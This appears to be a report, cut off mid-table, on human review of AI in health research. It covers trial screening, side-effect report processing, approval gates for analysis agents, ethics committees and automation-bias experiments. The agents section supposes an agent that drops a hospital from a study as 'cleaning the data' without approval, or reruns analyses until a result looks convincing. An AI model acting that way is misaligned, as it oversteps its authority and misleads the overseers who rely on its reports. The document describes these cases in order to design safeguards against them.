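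Tests against human reviewers show that screening programs miss some eligible patients. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, two reviewers judged which of 85 patients qualified for which trials, and a third settled seven disagreements. The best of three language models found 92.2% of the matches the reviewers had confirmed, and the other two found about 84% and 83%. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models' results differed from the reviewers' judgments more often on longer criteria, so trial staff could check every chart against those criteria themselves.

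People who read charts by hand also make mistakes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* reports that in an earlier test, RECTIFIER judged 13 criteria with 97.9% to 100% accuracy, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff. *Translating evidence into practice* also found that a version of TrialGPT, a tool that matches patients to trials, missed fewer eligible patients than manual screening did.

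A program that is accurate on single criteria can still wrongly reject many eligible patients. Suppose it judges each of 13 criteria correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated. An eligible patient has to pass all 13, so her chance of being accepted is 0.99¹³, or about 88%, which means the program would reject about one eligible patient in eight.

The missed patients may also differ from the rest. Someone who rarely sees a doctor has shorter notes, and a program may not find enough in them to mark her as eligible. Researchers at Mass General Brigham found no significant differences by race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled by the two methods. But with only 54 enrolled patients, they could easily have missed a real difference.

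A program can also refer unclear cases to a person. TrialTriage emails the investigator a question and uses the reply to classify the patient. Its developers have tried it only on artificial cases, and a language model still has to interpret the reply. The model could take "probably fine, but check her last scan" as a yes.

### Processing reports of side effects

In pharmacovigilance, safety staff look for patterns in the suspected side effects that doctors, patients and companies report after a medicine goes on sale. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) brought together regulators, companies and academics to agree on how to use AI in this work. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (CIOMS, 2025) combines their recommendations with examples of real systems and pilots.

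How much people should check depends on how badly an error could hurt someone and how much the decision relies on the program. A missed duplicate report usually matters little, while a late warning about a dangerous drug could harm thousands of people. CIOMS suggests starting with a lot of human review and reducing it as evidence of good performance grows. If no person is in or on the loop, the organisation should justify that with a risk assessment.

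An organisation also has to check what a program leaves out. Suppose a program sorts reports into serious and non-serious, and staff discover that it labelled a patient's hospital admission as non-serious. Checking the reports labelled serious won't reveal other mistakes of this kind. The better response, given by CIOMS, is to review every report the program labelled non-serious until staff understand and fix the problem.

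In one pilot that CIOMS describes, a language model extracted details from incoming reports at a drug company, and staff checked every output. The model filled in an average of 69.4 items per case, of which staff had to correct 2.4. The company estimated that using the model saved about 20 minutes per case, even with these checks.

Organisations can be slow to reduce such checks. Another company has used a translation program for reports since 2021. Human translators still check every translation, although fewer than 10% now need correction, and their edits help to retrain the program. The team is considering checking only a sample, with the sample size varying by language.

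#### Duplicates that nobody can check

A regulator with about 30 million reports has a harder problem, because several people may report the same case, for instance a patient, her doctor and the drug's manufacturer. If staff count these reports as separate cases, a side effect looks more common than it is, but if they wrongly merge reports about different patients, they may overlook a real danger.

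The regulator uses a program that compares reports, groups likely duplicates and picks one report to represent each group. About 8,000 new reports arrive every day, so people can't confirm every decision the program makes. When medical reviewers study a particular set of cases, they can inspect the groups and choose a different report to represent a group.

An early test of the method showed the missed-case problem. In one set of reports, every pair the program flagged was a real duplicate, but it found only 13% of the known duplicates. A reviewer who checked only the flagged pairs would have found no errors. The developers later improved the program considerably, and it outperformed the regulator's earlier methods on 2,300 reports that reviewers had labeled.

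Random samples, which work for checking rejected trial patients, are nearly useless for testing a program that finds duplicate reports. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of a million reports have a duplicate, a random pair has a one in ten million chance of matching. Testers therefore have to search for likely duplicates and add them to the test. The duplicates they find tend to be the easy ones, which makes the program look better than it is.

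According to CIOMS, the regulator intended to audit the program regularly but still had no solid plan for checking its quality in routine use. No one had investigated how removing duplicates affects the statistics staff use to spot new dangers, either. This program processes more records than any other system described here, and people check the smallest share of its work.

Human judgment is an uncertain standard in this field too. Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused a particular side effect, and organisations differ on how sure they must be before calling two reports duplicates. CIOMS recommends written labeling rules, several assessors for at least some cases, and assessors who don't know which program they are testing. Past decisions need particular care when used as the correct answers in a test, because staff may have made them under rules that have since changed.

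### Agents that run whole analyses

An agent can do all of these tasks in one run and then write up the result. Checking only the final report is risky because a bad choice early on affects everything after it.

Suppose the antibiotic team's agent runs its program and finds no patients from the smallest hospital, because that hospital stores its drug doses in a table the agent hasn't opened. The agent could look for the table, leave the hospital out, or count doctors' orders instead of doses. The program would run without an error message in all three cases. Looking for the table would be a way to fix the problem, but the other two choices would change who is in the study.

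Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, propose that an agent should need a person's approval for changes of the second kind. They write about the analysis of biological data such as genomes, but the idea carries over easily to patient records. They would let an agent fix a missing file or a typing error by itself, under rules agreed beforehand. It would have to stop at an approval gate before it changed:

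- the study population, for example by leaving out a hospital
- the primary estimand, which is the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate, such as the difference in kidney damage within 30 days
- the statistical model, or the causal or clinical meaning that the report gives to a result
- the public release of sensitive information, where the agent's request would go to the output checkers

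Each gate should have a named reviewer, the evidence the reviewer needs, and conditions for approval or rejection. The team should also record any later override. If the investigator refuses to leave out the smallest hospital, Ang and colleagues would let the agent continue with a weaker claim. It could produce a table for the other three hospitals and label it exploratory, but it couldn't present the table as the study's answer.

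Different gates need different reviewers. Software can check whether a program ran properly and produced plausible files. A medical expert should review who is in the study and which groups the agent compares, and a statistician may need to review the main statistical claims. In the earlier cohort-building test, 17 runs produced complete but wrong results. An automatic check for missing files would probably have passed them all, so a person would have had to compare the selected patients with the study's definition to find the errors.

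If a team keeps only the last successful run, a reviewer also can't tell whether the agent repeatedly adjusted its analysis until a result looked convincing. Suppose the two antibiotics are equally safe and the agent tries 20 unrelated analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, but the reviewer would still see only one of the 20 analyses. Ang and colleagues therefore want teams to keep a record of retries and changed settings.

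A second agent is a poor substitute for a second human reader because, if both agents use the same language model, they may misread "father on dialysis" in the same way and agree on the wrong answer.

These gates are still a proposal. Ang and colleagues searched the published literature in July 2026 and found systems with partial safeguards. AutoBA, for example, runs in a restricted environment, and specialists reviewed its plans, code and results. But experts often assessed a system's work only afterwards, when they could no longer stop a bad choice from affecting later steps. They excluded preprints from the search, where much work on agents first appears, so some teams may already use stricter controls.

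Someone has to decide which changes are important enough to need a person's approval. If the agent decides, it may treat leaving out a hospital as "cleaning the data" and go ahead without asking for approval. A team could guard against this by keeping the study's definitions in a file the agent can't edit, and by having separate software stop the run whenever the number of patients from any hospital changes sharply.

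Ang and colleagues admit that experts can approve familiar but unsuitable methods. They suggest measuring how much time each gate takes, how often reviewers disagree or override the agent, and what errors they find. A gate is worth keeping if its reviewers repeatedly find wrongly defined patient groups. If a gate takes an hour a week and its reviewer never finds an error, the team should test the reviewer with a few planted mistakes before removing the gate.

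## What must a study protocol and an ethics committee settle about human review?

Approval gates, random samples and planted mistakes all take staff time, so a team has to plan for them before a study starts. The plan belongs in the protocol, the document that sets out what the researchers will do and how. A research ethics committee can then ask who will check the programs and what happens if they go wrong. But many health data projects never go to a committee, and committees review others before anyone knows how the programs will behave.

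These problems are the subject of WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), which WHO published on 21 July 2026. It covers three kinds of research:

- research on health data that uses AI, such as the invented antibiotic study's comparison of kidney damage
- research that uses AI tools to do part of the work, such as finding participants or analysing results
- research on an AI tool itself, such as a trial of the kidney model on hospital wards

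One project can do all three, and the committee's main concern changes with each. For the comparison, the committee would ask whether the team may use the records and whether a wrong finding could harm people. If a program selects the participants, the committee would also ask whom it misses. Once the kidney model is in use on a ward, the main concern is that a mistake could harm a patient there.

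AI tools can also take over conversations that researchers used to have with participants. In one study that WHO describes, a chatbot explained a project to potential participants and quizzed them before they consented. This took 44 minutes, compared with 76 in person. Most participants liked it, but the study wasn't randomised, and WHO warns that a chatbot may be unsuitable for children and vulnerable adults. If a study uses a chatbot this way, its protocol should specify how participants can reach a researcher instead.

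### What to write down before a model reaches patients

Suppose the antibiotic team wants to try its kidney model on ten wards. Staff on five of them will see each patient's risk score, and staff on the other five will work as usual. The protocol might settle the main questions like this:

| Question | Possible answer in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Who sees the score? | The patient's doctors, nurses and pharmacist, and the patient if she asks |
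| Who may override it? | A pharmacist or doctor may order tests for any low-risk patient; only a doctor may cancel them for a high-risk patient |
| Who hears about errors? | Staff report a suspected fault the same day to a named investigator, who checks whether it affects other patients |
| May the model change? | Only if the ethics committee agrees to the new version |
| When does the trial stop? | When kidney damage among low-risk patients reaches a limit set in advance |

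The first question can decide whether a project should go ahead. In 2021, New Zealand legalised assisted dying for people who meet certain criteria, including an illness likely to end their life within six months. People became interested in using an algorithm to identify patients within that time frame, which seemed feasible. But a national group that reviews AI for the health service asked where and when the prediction would appear, who could see it, and how seeing it might affect anyone involved in the patient's care. Even an accurate prediction could do harm, for example if a patient's daughter read it over a nurse's shoulder.

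The override rule is stricter for cancelling tests because missed kidney damage is worse than an unnecessary blood test.

A stopping rule needs to specify how many bad outcomes would pause the trial. Suppose the team expects 1% of low-risk patients to lose kidney function, or five of the first 500. It could pause the trial if ten or more do. If the true rate is 1%, the team would still pause the trial by chance about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 3%, it would pause about 93% of the time, but at 2% it would do so only a little more than half the time. Checking more often would find a problem sooner but cause more false alarms, unless the team also raised the limit for the early checks.

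This rule works only if somebody looks for the damage, and the wards test only high-risk patients daily. The protocol should therefore require at least one blood test for every patient before she goes home. Someone outside the team should also be able to stop the trial, because investigators who have spent three years on a model may want to wait for a few more patients.

Patients need some of this information too. WHO says researchers should always explain the central role of AI in plain language and may need to disclose its known error rate. They don't necessarily have to explain how the model reaches each result, since doctors also test medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. If the study puts data into a model from which they can't be erased, participants may need to know this before they agree to take part.

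#### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Several guidelines list what researchers should write about a trial of an AI system. The one for protocols, SPIRIT-AI, is set out in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Its developers started with 26 possible items and, after a survey of 103 people, a meeting of 31 and a pilot with 34, settled on 15 to add to the standard list for trials. Investigators should describe the AI system clearly, including instructions for its use. According to WHO, only one of the new items deals specifically with research ethics, the one on whether and how others can get access to the system or its code.

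CONSORT-AI, which covers published results, asks authors to describe any analysis of the system's errors and how they found those errors, "where applicable". The team can't analyse errors it never recorded, so it has to plan for this item in the protocol.

DECIDE-AI covers early, usually small, tests of decision support with patients. It includes safety and human factors, meaning how people work with the system. For the kidney trial, that might mean watching whether pharmacists open the score, and whether they still ask patients about other medicines after seeing it.

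These guidelines make a trial easier to judge, but they don't set a standard for human review. A protocol could state clearly that one pharmacist covers all ten wards at night, and the ethics committee would still have to decide whether one is enough.

### Running the model in silence first

Before staff see any scores, the team can run a silent trial. The model scores current patients, but the scores don't reach the people treating them. The team later compares the scores with what happened to the patients.

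WHO describes a project with much the same arrangement. University researchers wanted to train a program on 25,000 microscope images to identify bacteria and fungi. They would test it in clinics, but nobody would base a clinical decision on its results during the research. The ethics committee asked how the researchers would ensure this. The question was sensible because a researcher who also treats patients can't easily forget a result she has seen.

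A silent trial is good at finding technical failures, such as blood results from one hospital arriving six hours late or a model that would flag far too many people. One large American supplier of electronic health records released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers later reported that the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts for nearly one in five hospital patients, though the company disputed their findings. A hospital could have measured both figures on its own patients by running the model silently for a few months before nurses received any alerts.

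But a silent trial can't test what people do with the output. Pharmacists might trust a wrong score, ignore a right one, or stop reading alerts after the first week. A silent trial also can't show whether the model improves care. In a randomised trial that WHO cites, an algorithm predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but deaths and length of stay didn't change.

Even the model's accuracy can be hard to measure in a silent trial, because staff keep treating patients and may prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model gives a man a high risk score for kidney damage. His doctor, who hasn't seen the score, is also worried and switches him to another antibiotic, and his kidneys recover. The team will count the score as a false alarm, although he might have developed kidney damage without the switch.

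The protocol must also settle what the team does if the silent model predicts that a woman is in serious danger and nobody on the ward seems to have noticed. Warning her doctor means the trial is no longer silent for her, but if the team says nothing, she may lose her kidneys while a researcher has the warning on a screen. Saying nothing is easier to defend early in the trial, when the team doesn't know whether the scores are meaningful. The protocol could bar everyone from seeing the scores until the trial ends, or send the most extreme ones to a named doctor who can examine the patient. Either is better than leaving the decision to whoever sees the score.

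### Why committees review too early or not at all

An ethics committee can insist on all this only if it receives the protocol. Under US federal rules, research on de-identified health records doesn't count as research with human participants, so it needs no committee review. According to WHO, the UK also exempts research that uses anonymised health data under an agreement. India's medical research council, by contrast, requires review when researchers reuse medical records. The antibiotic study could therefore need a committee's approval in India but not in the United States, even though its programs would make the same mistakes in both countries.

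These exemptions protect patients' identities reasonably well (though some supposedly anonymous data can be traced back to people), but they do not address wrong results.

Some research escapes independent ethics review because one organisation runs the experiment and another analyses the data. Facebook changed what users saw in their news feeds to find out whether it affected their emotions. The company says it reviewed the study internally. Cornell University, whose researcher worked on the results, decided that its own committee did not need to review the study because the researcher was only analysing existing data. No independent committee reviewed the experiment before it ran. A company could likewise test a kidney model on patients, call it product improvement, and pass the data to a university afterwards.

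When research does reach a committee, the review usually happens before the study starts, as international guidelines require. Committees are supposed to review it again while the study is running, but WHO says they often don't because they lack the resources. Later review matters more when a study uses a program, because a committee that approves the kidney model in January can't know that one hospital will change its laboratory equipment in June and make the scores unreliable. WHO also says that an AI product can reach the market as little as 12 months after the research is published, which leaves little time for anyone else to notice such a problem.

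WHO doesn't prescribe which projects committees should review. One option it suggests is sorting them by risk, with full review for the riskiest and perhaps a faster route for the rest. But someone has to judge the risk before the committee sees the project, and researchers in a hurry will be tempted to rate it low. WHO suggests that committees could ask for an independent risk assessment, which would help if they can find an assessor and someone to pay for the work.

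### What committees in Tanzania say they can do

*Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (Haule, Mloka and Aboud, 2026) reports interviews with 15 members and ten office heads from ten Tanzanian ethics committees, conducted between October 2023 and June 2024. The main worries were money and expertise.

The committees had written procedures for research in general but none for AI. Staff had to work out how the existing rules applied, which slowed reviews. Only one of the 15 members was an information technologist, and committees often relied on outside experts, who weren't always available. One member said some protocols wait two or three months for review because there isn't enough money. Committees pay members to attend meetings, so without funds they can't meet regularly.

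One head of office said staff could check that forms were complete, but that judging an algorithm's fairness or bias was "beyond our capacity". Another called monitoring after approval "nearly impossible". If these limits are typical, even a carefully written stopping rule may depend entirely on the research team, because nobody from the committee will check whether the team follows it.

These are people's accounts of their own committees, and Haule and colleagues didn't examine the committees' decisions. Staff who want more funding also have a reason to stress the difficulties, and things may have changed since 2024. But WHO describes the same shortages of time, training and technical knowledge among committees worldwide, many of whose members are volunteers.

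In the meantime, a committee without an AI expert can still ask useful questions, such as who sees the score overnight and who can switch the model off.

### Sharing the work with other bodies

WHO concludes that ethics committees can't do all of this and that reviewing every AI study could overwhelm them. It wants other organisations to take on some of the work.

| Body | When it can step in | What it could do | Main weakness |
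|---|---|---|---|
| Data access committee | When researchers ask for data | Act as the main check on studies exempt from ethics review | May overlook harm to groups; may need more resources |
| Funder | Before it pays, and when researchers report back | Require researchers to identify AI risks and complete ethics training | May care more about its return on investment |
| Journal | Before publication | Use reviewers trained in AI and ethics; ask for data or code | The research is over, and preprints avoid peer review |
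| Regulator | Before a product goes into use | Check that researchers dealt with the risks an ethics committee found | Many countries have no agency able to do this |

This arrangement would leave gaps in the oversight of the antibiotic study. No regulator will look at the study if the team publishes only totals, and there is no outside funder if the university pays for the work itself. Only the data access committee would remain, and it normally checks whether a project fits what patients agreed to. It would also have to check how often the note-reading program is wrong, and it may have no more computer scientists than the ethics committee does.

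The protocol should also state which body will check each risk and by when. Otherwise a journal may assume that the ethics committee examined the model, when the committee left that to the regulator.

#### Review after the research is finished

An earlier paper, *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools* (Samuel and Derrick, 2019), proposes adding a review at the end. It covers programs that predict a population's health, for example by spotting epidemics. One such program, Google Flu Trends, estimated flu outbreaks from people's internet searches and missed the peak of the 2013 flu season in the United States. An ethics committee could hardly have foreseen that error from reading the plan.

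Under one proposal, researchers would put algorithms intended for wide use into a national repository, where others could test them on their own data. A committee of academics, professionals, users and lay people would then examine the data and the testing, and ask for more tests if necessary. The committee could belong to an existing agency, such as a medicines regulator. The Netherlands has a similar process for tests that predict a person's appearance from DNA. Researchers have to publish the evidence for a new test, and parliament has to check it, before the police can use the test.

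A late review has the advantage of results to examine. For the kidney model, reviewers could see how many patients it missed and whether pharmacists corrected it. But the review would come too late for anyone harmed during the trial, so Samuel and Derrick propose it as an extra layer, not a replacement. It could also go out of date. Samuel and Derrick point out that an algorithm needs new tests in each country and that some algorithms keep changing as they receive more data. They mention a provisional licence as one answer.

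#### Review whenever the use changes

A third approach ties review to events. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research*, worry about data and models that outlive the arrangements for controlling them. For example, patients may have agreed to a study in 2015, and ten years later a company is selling a model based on their records. The consent forms and contracts may still exist, but nobody has the power to stop the model from being used.

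In their framework, an organisation keeps a register of its datasets and models, which can be a simple spreadsheet. A new review begins when something important changes, for instance when the team links the data to another source, sends them abroad, gives them to a company or starts using a model on patients. Reviewers then ask six questions:

- Who permits the current use?
- Which body can review it and step in?
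- Is it research, care or product development, and so which rules apply?
- Do the data still represent the people they came from?
- Who makes sure that the model still works safely and fairly?
- Who can pause it, correct it or withdraw it?

Each answer gets a score from 0 (the arrangement is intact) to 3 (it has broken down). The total places the project at a stage from 0 to 4. A total of 6 to 9 is stage 2 and calls for a repair plan. A total of 10 to 13 is stage 3, and the organisation should restrict or suspend use while a review board investigates.

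Adebamowo and colleagues apply this to a real case. A London hospital trust, the Royal Free, gave DeepMind large numbers of patient records for Streams, an app to help staff deal with sudden kidney injury. According to WHO, the project had no approval from an ethics committee. The UK's data protection regulator later found that the trust had broken data protection requirements, partly because it hadn't told patients enough. The project scores 2 on four of the questions and 1 on the other two. The total of 10 would put it at stage 3 if use continued without repairs.

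The example shows how the scoring works, but it's a weak test because everyone already knew the project had gone wrong. The developers say the cut-offs are unvalidated and are meant to help reviewers decide what to look at first. They want studies of whether different reviewers give the same project the same score.

Adding up the scores can also hide a serious problem. If nobody can switch off a model but everything else is in order, it scores 3 on the last question and 0 on the rest, and a total of 3 only puts it on "watch". A hospital that sorted its projects by total score alone would place this one near the bottom of the list. The framework's separate criteria could still identify the problem, since the breakdown of one critical arrangement may be enough to meet them when nobody can fix it.

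The list of triggers is the most useful part for the antibiotic team. Moving the kidney model from old records to a ward would automatically start a new review, even if a committee had approved the original study years earlier. A small hospital could adopt that rule without using the scores.

### Can a language model help the committee?

A committee with 30 long protocols and five volunteers may be tempted to give some of the reading to a language model. WHO says people already assume that some committees do. It also says a model could make decisions more consistent, speed up the reading, relieve members of routine work and remind them of relevant principles and past cases.

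The model could also report a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one. A committee member who pastes a drug company's protocol into a public chatbot may disclose confidential plans. Members may defer to the model instead of using their own judgment, a particular danger where they are still learning the work. A model trained on one country's decisions may also give poor advice about another's customs and laws.

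WHO cites a test by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2025) of four general language models that were not designed for ethics review. With suitable prompts, the models gave appropriate information about informed consent. They did less well at judging whether a placebo group was acceptable, identifying risks to participants and suggesting how to reduce them.

Stronger models have come out since, so the test is a poor guide to what a committee could get today. The tasks still differ, though. Checking a consent form partly means comparing it with a list of required contents, while judging a placebo group requires knowing what treatment the patients would otherwise get and how much they could lose by going without it. A committee could try a current model on protocols it has already reviewed and count how many of the serious problems the model finds.

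Some tasks are fairly safe to delegate. Committees already use software for searching and translation, and WHO suggests that a model could check whether applications meet the submission requirements. If the model wrongly marks a form as missing, the applicant will point it out.

A model's list of possible ethical problems is riskier, because committee members may discuss only what is on it. They should write down their own concerns before they read the list. Researchers could also use a model to get a protocol past the committee, by rewording awkward passages until the model's warnings disappear while leaving the study itself unchanged.

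Ethics committees improve studies by discussing them among themselves and with the researchers, and WHO says AI shouldn't replace this deliberation. Suppose a nurse on the committee points out that no pharmacist works on the wards after eight in the evening, so nobody will question a low score overnight. The investigator hadn't thought of this and agrees to have the doctor on call check the scores. A good language model might have identified the same problem, but it couldn't commit the hospital to anything or be held responsible for a dangerous trial. These reasons for human deliberation will still apply even if models get better at spotting problems.

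It depends, though, on committees actually deliberating. WHO admits that overworked members may end up ticking boxes, and no one is deliberating on a protocol while it sits unread for three months. Software that takes over the paperwork could give such a committee more time for discussion, but the committee would still need someone who can tell when the model has missed the main risk. WHO suggests that committees share expertise through networks, or that a country or region set up one specialist committee for AI research, which might be more realistic than finding a computer scientist for each of Tanzania's 17 committees.

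## Do human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes?

A trial of the invented kidney model depends on pharmacists noticing when a low-risk score is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, usually by showing doctors advice the researchers know is faulty. The doctors miss many of the errors, though the number varies a lot between tasks. Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinical care, so people running a health data project have to judge how far it applies to a nurse reading notes or a clerk matching records.

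### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each looked on a standard scale. They believed that an AI system was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

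| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

The table doesn't show how many of those mistakes the suggestions caused because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers didn't compare these results with radiologists reading without AI. Radiologists gave the wrong rating about a fifth of the time even with a correct suggestion, so they would probably have got some of the 12 wrong without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

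In a smaller study from July 2026, ten readers assessed mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final analysis. In those 14 cases, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool.

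False alarms weren't as harmful. The tool marked something as suspicious in 14 normal cases, but readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the tool and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area without the tool, but two did so with it, even though it had highlighted three areas. The tool gave those areas scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

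The study had only ten readers, and all of them read without the tool first, so something else may have changed in the six weeks before they used it. The tool was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening. Still, these limitations are unlikely to explain a drop of 32 percentage points. If nurses behave similarly, they will be better at rejecting a wrong "kidney disease" label than at finding a patient the program missed.

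### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

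Physicians who received sound advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This is an average across six cases, and both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the whole gap came from the three cases with faulty advice, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

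Physicians who took the course still missed some of the algorithm's mistakes. We can't tell whether the course helped, because the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

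That sounds like a success, and for the physicians it was. But the published counts also make it possible to work out how they would have done as reviewers of CORA:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) but gave a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (10%). They would have scored higher by accepting every answer, since CORA was right 87.5% of the time.

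All 31 corrections came from physicians who had already chosen the right answer by themselves. In another 44 cases, the physician and CORA both started out wrong, and the physician never reached the right answer. This suggests that a reviewer who doesn't know the answer won't find it by studying a wrong one, at least when she has only the model's answer and its sources. A dermatologist with a real patient could look at the skin again or take a sample.

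### Do explanations, training or warnings help?

CORA cited sources so that physicians could see the evidence behind its answers, which seems an obvious way to help reviewers catch mistakes. Each physician judged whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and the physician had initially been wrong, physicians who thought a source supported CORA's answer switched to it 76.9% of the time, while those who didn't switched 34% of the time.

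The same effect hurt the physicians when CORA was wrong. Those who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported it. The numbers are small, and because Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign the citations, some of the difference may come from harder questions. But the risk is plausible. A nurse who sees "kidney disease" next to a highlighted sentence about dialysis may confirm the label without noticing that the sentence is about the patient's father.

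Other kinds of explanation also have mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations didn't remove this loss of accuracy.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, an ordered list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning.

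| Output from GPT-4 | Model's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

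Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this very well, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Some of the benefit may have come from the model itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The step-by-step format still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct, but it made no significant difference in cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

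More surprisingly, radiologists who saw a ranked list, a format WHO suggests using, followed a wrong first choice more than twice as often as the other radiologists. They may have taken the list as a sign that the alternatives had already been considered. However, the errors occurred on somewhat different cases in each format, which may explain part of the difference.

A warning attached to each case looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They all diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. Three other language models from different families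 supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The physicians got both kinds of warning together, so the trial can't show which one worked. The errors were also unusually easy for other models to detect because the researchers had inserted them. If ChatGPT misreads an ambiguous note without an inserted error, the other models may misread it the same way and show a green light. A project should therefore test such warnings on its program's real errors before relying on them.

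### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic chatbot

In the experiments so far, the doctor who received the advice was making the diagnosis herself. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) studies an arrangement closer to review in a data project, in which a program does the work and a person checks it afterwards.

The chatbot g-AMIE interviews a patient by text but must not give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program screens every message for such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads the note and draft alongside the full transcript and can edit them. The physician then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, so no medical advice reaches the patient without a physician's approval.

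Actors playing patients in 60 scenarios spoke to g-AMIE and, for comparison, to two groups of clinicians who followed the same rules. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or a program had conducted each interview.

The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without changes, in 93.3% of scenarios. But across all three groups, they saw a clinically significant reason to change about 40% of the sections they reviewed. They often added tests or more urgent care, and they shortened g-AMIE's long notes. They could also consistently correct details the chatbot had made up.

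But the edits didn't improve the diagnoses. Independent physicians compared the notes before and after editing. Judging by their ratings, the edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. The treatment plans didn't get significantly better either.

One possible reason the reviews didn't improve the diagnoses is that the chatbot's first diagnosis was right in about 82% of scenarios, which left few to correct. Reviewers also sometimes deleted the reasons for a diagnosis to save space, and the independent physicians may have preferred to keep them. In interviews, some reviewers complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly. A record of these reviews would have shown conscientious doctors making many changes, but not that the diagnoses were no better.

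Checking g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a whole text consultation, though the saving is approximate because the consultation time comes from an earlier study. The reviewers also found the work demanding, perhaps because the notes were so long. The more useful finding for the antibiotic team is that reviewers could correct made-up details when they had the transcript, because a nurse checking an extracted diagnosis against the original note has a similar task.

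### Are people and AI together better than either alone?

A person using AI can do better than they would alone but still worse than the AI alone, as happened with CORA. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for this pattern in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

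The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone beat the people, adding people made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
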